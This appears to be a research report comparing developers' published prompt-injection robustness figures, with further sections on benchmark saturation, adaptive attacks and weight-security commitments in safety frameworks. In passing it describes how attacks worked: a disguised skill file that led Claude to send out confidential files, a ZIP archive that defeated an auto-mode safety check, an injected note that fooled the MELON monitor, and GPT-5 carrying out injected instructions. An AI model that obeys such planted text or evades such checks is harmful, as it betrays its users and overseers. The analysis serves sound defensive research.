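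The Sonnet 5 card also compared Anthropic's models with rivals' in a one-week bounty with 11 new scenarios. Gray Swan hid the models' identities from the human red-teamers, who succeeded in 0.19% of attempts against both Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, 3.08% against GPT-5.5 and 6.66% against Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. This was a much harder comparison than the one Anthropic had published in November.

OpenAI and Meta both published new results on 9 July. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) added a second row to its prompt injection table, for stronger attacks on web search and on function-calling, which a model uses to operate other software. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of three new models, scored 1.000 on connectors but 0.910 on the stronger attacks. GPT-5.1 scored 0.423 on those attacks and GPT-5.4 scored 0.697, while OpenAI left the entry for GPT-5.5 blank.

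Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) shows a much larger improvement. The table gives the success rates for single attacks from Meta's two reports.

| Model | AgentDojo, April | ART, April | AgentDojo, July | ART, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | – | – | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Muse Spark | 11.7% | 6.7% | 11.9% | 6.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 0.2% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | – | 0.5% | 0.1% |
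| GPT-5.4 | 2.0% | 1.2% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.0% | 1.0% | 3.3% | 1.0% |

Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 through an API that let customers build agents with it, so the attacks now applied to a real product. It tested the model without added defences and advised customers to add their own. It acknowledged that the model did worse than the best models against some attacks, such as instructions hidden in files. Meta had nearly caught up with Claude on ART, but Anthropic had stopped using ART as its main comparison nine days earlier.

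OpenAI published its account of GPT-Red on 15 July, including the 0.05% result for direct injections. Nine days later, Anthropic released Opus 5 with results from its new benchmark. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quoted the main passage. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 16.5% against Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's cheaper new models did worse, at 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5.

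Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2026), wanted people to notice the model's resistance to injection, which he called more exciting than any of its other scores but "a bit buried in the system card". However, in the browser test, attacks on Opus 5 without safeguards succeeded 3.7% of the time, about four times the 0.93% rate for Sonnet 5. The rate fell to zero only with two extra layers of defence, one that looks for hidden instructions in incoming data and one that blocks dangerous actions.

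On 3 August, ten days after the Opus 5 card, OpenAI added a passage about GPT-Red to the GPT-5.6 card. It had used GPT-Red to attack all three models directly and indirectly, and the indirect scenarios were similar to those in the Arena. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported average success rates for indirect attacks of 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Anthropic's benchmark had put the three models in the opposite order, an early sign that developers' figures are hard to compare.

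Three days later, OpenAI released updated models for everyday use in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026) again gives only a connector score, 1.000 for Sol. In September, the *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra described the model as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than Sol. The overview gives no injection rate and refers readers to the full system card.

The table shows the main disclosures from November 2025 to early September 2026. Most figures are attack success rates, where lower is better, but higher is better for OpenAI's scores.

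| Date | Developer and model | What the developer reported | Metric | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2025 | Google, Gemini 3 | General resistance | Improvement over earlier models | No absolute rate |
| Nov 2025 | Anthropic, Opus 4.5 | ART attacks, with rivals | Rate within 1, 10 and 100 attempts | 4.7%, 33.6%, 63.0% |
| Before Feb 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.2 | Agent JSK, PlugInject | Benchmark scores | No rates by product or for repeated attempts |
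| 5 Feb 2026 | Anthropic, Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | Rate within 200 attempts | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| 23 Apr 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Known attacks on connectors | Score, higher is better | 0.963 |
| 28 Apr 2026 | Meta, Muse Spark | AgentDojo and ART, with rivals | Rate for one attempt | 11.7%, 6.7% |
| 28 May 2026 | Anthropic, Opus 4.8 | Browser, 129 environments | Share of all attempts | 31.5% without safeguards, 0.5% with them |
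| 30 June 2026 | Anthropic, Sonnet 5 | Live bounty, with rivals | Share of all attempts | 0.19% |
| 9 July 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | Connectors; search and function-calling | Score, higher is better | 1.000; 0.910 |
| 9 July 2026 | Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | AgentDojo and ART, with rivals | Rate for one attempt | 0.7%, 0.3% |
| 24 July 2026 | Anthropic, Opus 5 | New Gray Swan benchmark, with rivals | Rate within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
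| 3 Aug 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red's direct and indirect attacks | Share of all attempts | 0.05%, 3.77% |
| 6 Aug 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | Known attacks on connectors | Score, higher is better | 1.000 |
| 3 Sept 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol | Description in the overview | No rate in the overview |

### Anthropic's part in the comparison it leads

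Anthropic chose which tests to present, when to publish them and which rivals to include, and its own models came first each time. It also decided when to replace ART. By Meta's figures, Muse Spark 1.1 and Opus 4.8 were only 0.2 percentage points apart on ART, but Muse Spark and Opus 5 were more than 14 points apart on the new benchmark. Anthropic had a good reason for the change, since buyers learn little from a test that several models nearly pass, but the change also made its lead easy to see again.

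The comparison has some protection against bias. Gray Swan ran the bounty and built the new benchmark with Anthropic, the British and American government institutes and other developers. Anthropic tested Claude without its safeguards, so any safeguards on the rivals' public versions would have favoured the rivals. Anthropic also warned that the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro and its own Sonnet 4.6 were not directly comparable with the others, because contestants had developed the attacks against those two models.

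Meta's figures are better evidence because Meta had no reason to favor Claude. In both of its reports, attacks succeeded least often against an Anthropic model on AgentDojo and on ART, so Anthropic's choice of test doesn't fully explain Claude's lead. However, Meta tested only single attempts, and its figures don't confirm the size of the gap on the newer benchmark.

### How much did Anthropic influence its rivals?

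The order of events is consistent with Anthropic having influenced Meta. Meta cited Anthropic's system card as the source for two of Opus 4.6's hacking scores, so its staff had used the document that contained Anthropic's detailed injection rates. Three months later, Meta published its ART results alongside those of rivals, as Anthropic had done in November.

But Meta had other ways to learn about these tests. The Arena paper by Dziemian and colleagues has eleven co-authors from Meta and three each from OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta could have heard about ART from Gray Swan while they worked together. It also compared Muse Spark with rivals on subjects from biology to honesty, so the prompt injection comparison looks like part of a general habit rather than a response to Anthropic's chart.

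Meta's stated reasons fit its product plans. In April it tested for attacks on products it did not yet offer, and in July it launched one and reported that the attack success rate on ART had fallen from 6.1% to 0.3%. A company preparing to sell agents could be expected to do this whether or not Anthropic had published anything.

OpenAI's August update is the best candidate for a response to Anthropic. It came ten days after Anthropic reported that attackers were ten times as likely to succeed against Sol as against Opus 5. OpenAI amended a card it had published 25 days earlier rather than waiting for its next model. The update included indirect injection, the subject of Anthropic's comparison. OpenAI had previously given GPT-Red's success rate against Sol only for direct attacks.

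However, OpenAI had finished most of the work before the Opus 5 card appeared. By 15 July, it had trained GPT-Red, built its copy of the Arena and published the direct result. Ten days was probably enough time to run an existing attacker on three models and add three paragraphs and a table, but not to develop the method. OpenAI may always have planned to add the figures. If Anthropic had an effect, it was probably on when OpenAI published the update or how much it disclosed.

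The form of the update is also evidence against close imitation. OpenAI reported an average over all attempts and did not show how the rate rose with repeated attacks, although a copy of the Arena would have let it do so. It did not break the indirect results down by product, compare results with safeguards on and off, or include any rivals. It used scenarios like those in the Arena, but it referred to the shared contest and not to Anthropic. OpenAI staff had worked on that contest, so the company did not need Anthropic's card to learn about it.

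The fuller disclosure also had not become routine by August. OpenAI may have considered the indirect tests less important for the models it released three days later because those were for everyday chats, and the July versions remained in use for coding and office work. Even so, a company that had adopted Anthropic's standard would probably have included an indirect rate in both cards.

OpenAI doesn't mention a competitor in its explanation. It wrote in July that its latest models had become too good for the usual robustness tests, and that human red-teamers could not produce enough varied attacks for training. In August it presented the GPT-Red results as a complement to its existing tests. The omission is only weak evidence that Anthropic didn't influence OpenAI, because a company is unlikely to say publicly that it was responding to a rival's chart.

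The change in training began before the change in publication. OpenAI had used automated attackers in training every main model since GPT-5.3, and it dated its work on GPT-Red's predecessors to the six months before July, or from roughly January 2026. That was after Anthropic's November comparison, which could have encouraged the work, but before the Opus 4.6 card, so Anthropic's later, more detailed figures cannot have started it.

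Anthropic may also have influenced OpenAI through reviewers, who had begun to judge OpenAI's cards by Anthropic's. VentureBeat did so in February and June, and Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's card lacked many things that Anthropic's cards include. He also noted that it gave no details about the attacks on search and function-calling. OpenAI had introduced the search and function-calling test about a month after VentureBeat criticised the company for testing only connectors, possibly in response. But OpenAI also had scores for three older models. It may have been using the test privately for some time, or it may have gone back and tested those models in July.

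Pressure from customers and attackers would have affected all these companies in any case. Anthropic was selling agents that worked in browsers and with users' files, OpenAI had coding and office agents, and Meta was about to open its API. Days after Anthropic launched Claude Cowork in January, researchers at the security company PromptArmor hid instructions in a file disguised as a harmless "skill" document and got Claude to send out a user's confidential files. Any developer planning a similar product could see the danger. That same month, CAISI, a US government institute, asked for information on securing agents and warned that attackers could hijack them.

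Anthropic's comparisons were at least as embarrassing for Google as for OpenAI, but they were evidently not enough to make Google publish its own prompt injection rates. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than GPT-5.1 with a hundred attempts in the November chart, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did worse than GPT-5.5 in the June bounty. Yet VentureBeat's June comparison found no published injection rate for the Gemini 3 models. Google had moved the subject out of its model card, which pointed to a separate safety report, but that report did not list prompt injection among the areas Google's red-teamers had tested.

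On this evidence, Anthropic probably had a modest effect on what OpenAI published and when, and less effect on Meta. The launch of agents explains more of Meta's behaviour, and the Arena explains why the companies used such similar material. A more definite answer would need internal records showing, for example, when OpenAI decided to add indirect prompt injection results to its card.

Developers that disclosed more did not always do better on Anthropic's benchmark. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, but attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Sol 20.0% of the time, barely less than the 20.8% for GPT-5.5. Muse Spark, which had come last in Meta's own comparison in April, did better than every other model from outside Anthropic. Anthropic probably tested version 1.1, the first that Meta offered through an API. If so, a competitor's test supports Meta's report that the model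 had greatly improved.

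## Can published robustness figures be compared, and what do they show?

OpenAI and Anthropic measured similar success rates for a single indirect prompt injection attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol (3.77% and 3.1%, respectively), but their tests ranked the three GPT-5.6 models in opposite orders. Both results could be correct, because the companies used different attackers and scenarios, and a robustness figure depends on these as well as on the model.

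### Why figures for similar models differ

Published robustness figures are sometimes in different units. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model that score for robustness, which means an attack success rate of 2.87%. Gray Swan's tracker gives 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon, but that is the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. If OpenAI's figure is an average over single attempts, the rate for GPT-6 Sol within 15 attempts could be as low as 2.87%, if the same few scenarios fail every time, or about 35% (1 − 0.9713^15), if all scenarios are equally hard.

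The same data can produce different figures depending on what is counted. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou said of Gray Swan's early contest results that attackers broke 100% of the agents and that about 4% of chats led to a violation. In the first round of the Arena, attackers succeeded in 3.2% of all attempts but in 12.8% of the attempts they submitted for judging.

Testers also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a program to look for evidence such as stolen files, and separately had a language model judge each run from its record. Attacks succeeded less often against GPT-5.4 than against the small Llama 3.1 8B according to the language model (12.6% and 22.0%), but more often according to the program (19.6% and 13.9%).

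A model can resist attacks better in one kind of product than in another. Without safeguards, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded 0.45% of the time in Anthropic's coding test and 29.7% of the time in its browser test. The attacks differed too, since Gray Swan's tool Shade wrote the coding attacks and professional red-teamers wrote the browser attacks. The software that connects a model to its tools can also change the result. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had worked in a simple test program and repeated them on the same models in the commercial coding tools Claude Code and Codex CLI, where only 22% still worked.

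Attack success rates rise with extra attempts, and they can also rise in longer conversations. VentureBeat reported that when Promptfoo, an outside tester, tried to jailbreak GPT-5.2, its success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% once it could continue over several turns. A developer that tests only single messages would miss most of these jailbreaks.

Safeguards can also distort a comparison. For the Opus 5 card, Anthropic tested Claude without safeguards, but the rivals' public endpoints may have had some. Any filters on those endpoints would have lowered the success rate of attacks on the rivals' models, so Claude's real advantage may be larger than the published one.

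Almost any system can look secure when it is tested only against weak attacks. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces permission requests with an automatic safety check. An outside firm hired by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The researcher Johann Rehberger then tried a targeted attack, which worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample.

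Rehberger's web page led Claude to download a ZIP archive without telling it to do anything harmful. The archive contained an unknown program and a file with the same name as a standard system component. Claude refused to run the program and wrote its own script instead. But it ran the script inside the unpacked folder, so the script loaded the attacker's file instead of the real component.

A score of zero is compatible with a low true success rate. If the firm's 720 runs had been independent, a true success rate of 0.4% would have produced at least one success about 95% of the time. But ten runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike, and with only 72 independent trials, the true rate would have to be about 4% to give the same chance. Both calculations cover only attacks like the ones the firm tried, and Rehberger's was different.

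Finally, the result depends on how testers choose the attacks. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026) reported that all eight leading models tested failed in most of 147 office scenarios. PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. That claim may be out of date, because iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* cites a Gray Swan attack success rate of 2.5% within 15 attacks for Carbon. Security companies have a commercial reason to choose attacks that work.

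Two figures from the same tester may not be comparable either. Opus 5's attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts, from its system card, would put it ahead of every model in Gray Swan's later tracker, yet the tracker has Gemini first and Claude models close behind. Gray Swan may have used harder attacks or left out Opus 5. Testers can also use different parts of the same benchmark. The ART contest had 44 scenarios, but Anthropic gave ART results for Sonnet 5 on only 19 of them.

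### *The Attacker Moves Second*

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how much the attacker matters. The team, which included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tried to break 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the team's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

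The automated attacks all ran in a loop in which a program proposed attacks, scored them and used the best to write the next batch. One version used the target model's internal calculations to decide which words to change. Another trained a language model to write attacks by rewarding it when they succeeded, and a third had a language model make small changes to the most promising attacks. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work. They also held a contest in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand.

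| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of prompt injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classifiers screen the text | Above 90% |
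| PIGuard | A classifier screens the text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the defenses Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign had reported an attack success rate of 2%. On the same tasks, a better attacker succeeded more than 95% of the time.

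The attack on MELON shows how an attacker can use knowledge of a defence. MELON runs the agent once normally and once with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent takes the same action both times, the tool output probably contains an injection. The automated attacker found that it could evade this check by adding a note telling the model to ignore the malicious instructions if it was only summarising a file, so that the second run would not repeat the malicious action.

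People did even better than the programs. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human contestants together succeeded in all of them. The comparison favors the people, since there were hundreds of them and only one algorithm, but a real product can also have hundreds of attackers.

These results show that the original near-zero rates came mainly from weak attacks. The new rates don't predict what criminals will achieve, because Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power, and their program for attacking classifiers could see how confident the classifier was after each attempt. They still considered classifiers useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. They warned against comparing the 12 defences with one another because they had tested them on different benchmarks.

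### What to check before copying a defence

A developer that copies a defence because of its published score may get very little protection. Reflection's short passage telling agents to treat tool outputs as data is easy to copy and did well against a fixed message. Nguyen and colleagues similarly found that explicit instructions against injection cut the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% on a set of especially vulnerable tasks. But those attacks were not adapted to the defence, and the adaptive attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching suggest that defences of this kind fail once attackers adapt to them. If many companies adopt the same passage, attackers will also have more reason to study it.

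A defence that helps one model can harm another. The defensive instructions that Nguyen and colleagues tested raised the share of tasks completed under attack by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but lowered it by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B. Another defence, rewriting untrusted text before the model read it, made attacks succeed less often on average but slightly more often against GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B.

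A developer that copies a rival's defence has to attack its own version, using testers who know how the defence works, and check that the model can still do ordinary tasks. It may do better to copy the rival's training method. According to Nasr and colleagues, image-recognition researchers found that training against a fixed set of attacks gave little lasting protection. They got better results by generating new attacks against the model as it learned, much as OpenAI later did with GPT-Red.

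Anthropic cites *The Attacker Moves Second* in its cards for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 when it warns against relying on static benchmarks. Carlini worked at Anthropic and another main contributor to the paper worked at OpenAI, so both companies could have learned this from their own staff.

### Saturation and the replacement of ART

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models do so well on it that it can no longer distinguish between them. ART became saturated in little more than a year, so Anthropic replaced it. The high scores showed real progress against the attacks in the benchmark, which people had developed against older models, but they were much weaker evidence about new attacks. NIST, the American standards agency that includes CAISI, cites the growing resistance to known attacks as a reason to keep holding contests.

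Changing the test makes it harder to follow progress over time, because a better score may only mean that the new attacks are easier. Anthropic dealt with this by reporting Sonnet 5's results on both ART and its replacement, and by running older models on the new benchmark. On that benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5.

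The replacement may not stay useful for long. With one attempt, the attack success rate was 0.5% for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Opus 5. If Gray Swan ran each of the benchmark's 1,130 attacks once, those rates mean about six successes and two, a difference that could easily be chance. Anthropic still used the benchmark for the later Claude Mythos 5.1, which it called its most robust model to date on that test. Dziemian and colleagues expected static tests to go out of date and planned to update theirs every quarter.

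### Training on attacks that resemble the test

Gray Swan takes its benchmark attacks from the same contests that supply developers with training data. Partner developers receive the attacks on their own models and on models with public weights. Four of the 13 models in the Arena's first round had public weights. If the benchmark's attacks were spread evenly across these models, each partner received about 30% of them, plus the attacks on its own models.

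Developers are supposed to use these attacks to improve their defences, but this becomes a problem when a company then presents its benchmark score as evidence that its model resists attacks it has never seen. Even if the company removes exact copies of the attacks from its training data, the model may learn to recognise the scenarios or the harmful actions that attackers want. A developer that did not receive the data would not have this advantage.

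Nobody has shown that a developer trained on the benchmark. Anthropic says its models never see the 129 browser environments during training, but it gives no similar assurance with the Gray Swan results. The June bounty is a partial check because its scenarios were new. Sonnet 5 was far ahead of GPT-5.5 in the bounty too, so familiarity with old attacks probably doesn't explain its whole lead.

A company could provide better evidence by reporting separate rates for the attacks it received and those that Gray Swan withheld. A model that did much better on the attacks the company received might have memorised them. Gray Swan and the government institutes have all the data, so one of them would have to calculate the rate for the withheld attacks.

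### When a low rate comes from unfinished work

INFUSE, the benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, tests agents that work through a computer's command line. It has 40 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks, such as a code comment telling the agent to upload the user's private key. A language model judged whether the attacks succeeded. Across 19 models, the average success rate was 19.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%.

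Nguyen and colleagues warned that this result should not be taken as robustness. The test's spending limit cut Sonnet 4.6's runs short, and an agent that stops before it opens the poisoned file cannot follow the instructions inside. Even without an attack, Sonnet 4.6 completed only 62.5% of the tasks, compared with 92.5% for GPT-5.

The measured attack success rate is the share of runs in which the agent reaches the attack, multiplied by the share of those runs in which it obeys. Suppose one agent always reaches the attack and obeys 6% of the time, which gives a rate of 6%. Another reaches it in only 30% of runs but obeys in 15% of those, which gives a rate of 0.30 × 0.15 = 4.5%. The second agent looks safer even though it is two and a half times as likely to obey an attack it reaches. Raising its spending limit would probably increase its attack success rate, because it would reach the attack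 in more runs.

Anthropic avoided part of this problem in its browser test by choosing environments in which the model always sees the attack. Testers who can't do that can report how many runs ended early and how much ordinary work the agent finished.

### Do these benchmarks reward appearances?

Critics use "safetywashing" to mean presenting good publicity, or ordinary gains in capability, as progress in safety. They worry that a more capable model may score better on a safety benchmark simply because it understands the questions better. A developer could then advertise a safety improvement without having done any safety work.

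The available evidence suggests that prompt injection tests do not mainly measure capability. Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation of −0.28 between attack success and scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, so those scores would account for about 8% of the variation in attack success. Dziemian and colleagues also found a weak relationship between capability and robustness, and the highly capable Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable model in their contest.

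Greater capability can help the attacker. GPT-5 followed injected instructions in 26.3% of its INFUSE runs, compared with 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 often treated the attacker's instructions as a necessary part of the job and carried them out along with the user's task.

Benchmarks can reward the appearance of security, because a company can improve its published score by training on a popular test, choosing a weak attacker and quoting the result for its strongest product. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. Buyers who see only the headline score cannot tell such a defence from one that would resist those attacks.

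An imperfect test can still reveal when robustness gets worse, provided that developers keep using it and publish the results. Anthropic's browser test, for example, showed that Opus 5 was less robust than Sonnet 5, an earlier model from a less capable line. Buyers therefore cannot assume that a newer, more capable model is safer in every respect. One advantage of having an outsider run the test is that the company cannot quietly drop it after a bad result.

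*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) takes another approach, reporting how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300, while the test found no reliable jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A dollar cost is easier to interpret than a success rate with an unstated number of attempts, but it also depends on the attacker's skill, so a better attacker might still jailbreak those two models.

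### What a comparable report would contain

Researchers have proposed standards that would make such differences easier to see. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for reporting tests of whether models can help people make chemical or biological weapons. Under it, developers should name the exact model version, list the safeguards that were on, describe how they got the model to perform at its best, give the number of runs and the uncertainty, and say in advance what result would change their conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues thought the standard could easily be extended to areas such as cybersecurity. However, STREAM covers only how well a company reports a test, so a company could follow it fully and still use a weak attacker.

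*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that gathers results from many sources and shows what is missing. It covers AI benchmarks in general, with more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models. Of the individual results examined, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually had nothing to check it against. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the system's 5% threshold about half the time.

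Evaluation Cards also record which part of a benchmark a score comes from and how the testers calculated it. For ART, readers could then tell whether a rate covers 19 scenarios or all 44, and whether it is for one attempt or a hundred.

The table combines these proposals with the problems specific to robustness tests. Anthropic's Opus 5 card is one of the most detailed but leaves some gaps.

| What a comparable report would state | What the Opus 5 card gives |
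|---|---|
| Model version and reasoning setting | Yes |
| Kind of product tested | Separate results for coding, graphical interfaces and browsers |
| Safeguards in use | Results with and without them for Claude, unknown for rivals |
| Attacker's method and the models it practised on | Method named, but not the earlier models used to train the coding attacker |
| Where the attacks came from and how testers chose them | Yes for the Gray Swan benchmark |
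| Whether the developer trained on similar attacks | Only for the browser test |
| Success per attempt and per scenario | Yes for the adaptive tests |
| Ordinary tasks completed and runs cut short | Not given with the injection results |
| Uncertainty | No margins of error |

The missing margins of error matter most in small tests. Shade broke Opus 5 in one of 14 computer-use scenarios, or about 7%. If those scenarios were a random sample of the situations the model might face, the true share could plausibly be from less than 1% to about 34%.

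Most items in the table would give attackers little help. Where a detail might be dangerous, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include its statement in the report. Robustness reports could treat successful prompts the same way. An institute could confirm how strong the attacks were and whether the developer had trained on them, without publishing the attacks.

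## How did safety frameworks and commitments to protect model weights spread?

No one has published an attack success rate for the theft of model weights. Most of what outsiders know about how developers protect their weights comes from promises in safety frameworks, which twelve companies published between September 2023 and February 2025.

### From one policy to twelve

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks and traces the idea to METR's own work in 2023. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects the public versions of all twelve frameworks. The dates of the first versions show that the idea spread unevenly.

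| First version | Developer |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind |
| 17 June 2024 | Naver |
| 2 July 2024 | Magic |
| 3–17 February 2025 | Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere, NVIDIA |

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework 90 days after Anthropic's policy and five months before the Seoul summit of May 2024, so the promise companies made at the summit cannot explain it. Anthropic's example might explain it, but METR was pitching the same idea to companies, and in 2023 the British government set out what such frameworks should contain. Google DeepMind took almost eight months, longer than the "few months" in Anthropic's account, and published its framework in the same month as the summit. It may have followed Anthropic or wanted a framework ready for Seoul.

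Sixteen companies made the Seoul promise, and four more joined later. Naver and Magic published frameworks within two months of the summit, and then no new framework appeared for seven months. The last seven came out within 15 days of one another, around the Paris summit, which was the deadline. Companies that were simply copying Anthropic would have had no reason to publish so close together. METR counted 12 frameworks by December 2025, so at least eight of the 20 signatories had not published one that it counted.

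The deadline explains the timing of these companies' frameworks better than their content. Amazon's framework is built around "Critical Capability Thresholds", and Google DeepMind had introduced "Critical Capability Levels" nine months earlier. The wording is unusual enough that Amazon probably adapted it from DeepMind's framework. Microsoft grades risks as low, medium, high or critical, and OpenAI also uses "High" and "Critical", but this is much weaker evidence of copying because security staff have long graded software flaws in the same words. GovAI says that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Most likely, the later companies wrote frameworks because of the Seoul promise and followed the form of the earlier ones.

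### What the frameworks have in common

METR looked for nine elements in each framework. The table shows its counts separately for the five companies that had published frameworks by July 2024 and the seven that published theirs in February 2025.

| Element | First five | Later seven |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 5 | 7 |
| Accountability | 5 | 7 |
| Plans to update the framework | 5 | 7 |
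| Protection of model weights | 4 | 7 |
| Capability thresholds | 4 | 5 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 4 | 5 |
| Timing of evaluations | 5 | 4 |
| Conditions for halting development | 4 | 4 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full capabilities | 3 | 4 |

All twelve frameworks share only elements that a company can satisfy in many ways. The later companies were less likely to say when they would test their models or what would make them stop building one. A company that mainly wanted to keep a promise to publish a framework would probably leave out such awkward details, but with so few companies the difference could be due to chance.

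Eleven of the twelve companies, including all the later ones, wrote something about protecting weights; only Naver did not. But METR counted an element as present however weak it was. NVIDIA, for example, qualified by saying that it would at first restrict a frontier model's weights to essential personnel and have "rigorous security protocols" in place. METR also used the versions current in late 2025, so it judged xAI by its fuller August framework rather than the draft xAI wrote for the Paris deadline.

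### RAND's five levels

On RAND's scale, level 1 means protection against amateurs, level 3 against crime syndicates and insiders, level 4 against theft by state-level attackers in general, and level 5 against the most capable states. Anthropic quotes RAND as saying that level 5 is "currently not possible".

Google DeepMind adopted levels in line with RAND's. In the 2025 version of its framework, it recommends level 2 for models that could give significant help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, level 3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate that research. Magic drew on RAND's recommendations without assigning levels. Other developers described the attackers in their own words or listed security measures without saying which attackers those measures should stop.

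| Developer | What its framework said about weights in late 2025 |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | RAND-style levels 2 to 4, depending on the model's capabilities |
| Magic | Make theft extremely difficult for non-state attackers, and eventually for states |
| G42 | Four levels of its own, the highest against theft with state support |
| Anthropic | Stop most attackers, including criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and untargeted state hacking |
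| Microsoft | For high-risk models, stop most cybercrime groups and insiders |
| xAI | Stop a motivated non-state attacker |
| OpenAI | Practices such as access management and auditing |
| Amazon | Encryption, isolated networks and hardware security tokens |
| Cohere | General company security, with tighter access to unreleased weights |
| Meta | Access limited to a core team, or to a few experts for the riskiest models |
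| NVIDIA | Access limited at first to essential personnel |

The same security level number can mean different things in different frameworks. G42's level 2 should make it highly unlikely that even a state-sponsored group could obtain the weights, which is far more than RAND's level 2 requires. Microsoft's wording for high-risk models is close to RAND's level 3, and it could have come from RAND, another company or ordinary security practice.

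Developers that use similar scales can still choose different levels of protection for similar dangers. DeepMind chose level 2 for biological weapons, which is below the level at which RAND expects protection from crime syndicates. Anthropic applies its ASL-3 standard to models with similar capabilities, and that standard does cover organised cybercrime.

Anthropic's standard changed over time, so even a company that copied it exactly would have had to choose which version to copy. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic removed all sophisticated insiders from the list of people its ASL-3 security had to stop. Until then it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. Anthropic argued in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that few employees could steal a model, and that someone who wanted help with a weapon was more likely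 to get it through a jailbreak. This argument is reasonable for biological weapons, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic had to meet it, since Anthropic activated ASL-3 that same month.

### What developers now say they do

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its framework. OpenAI said it had secured the model's internal development and use with measures including stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights. The company also monitors everything the model does, including its written reasoning, and runs an alignment test that can block internal use.

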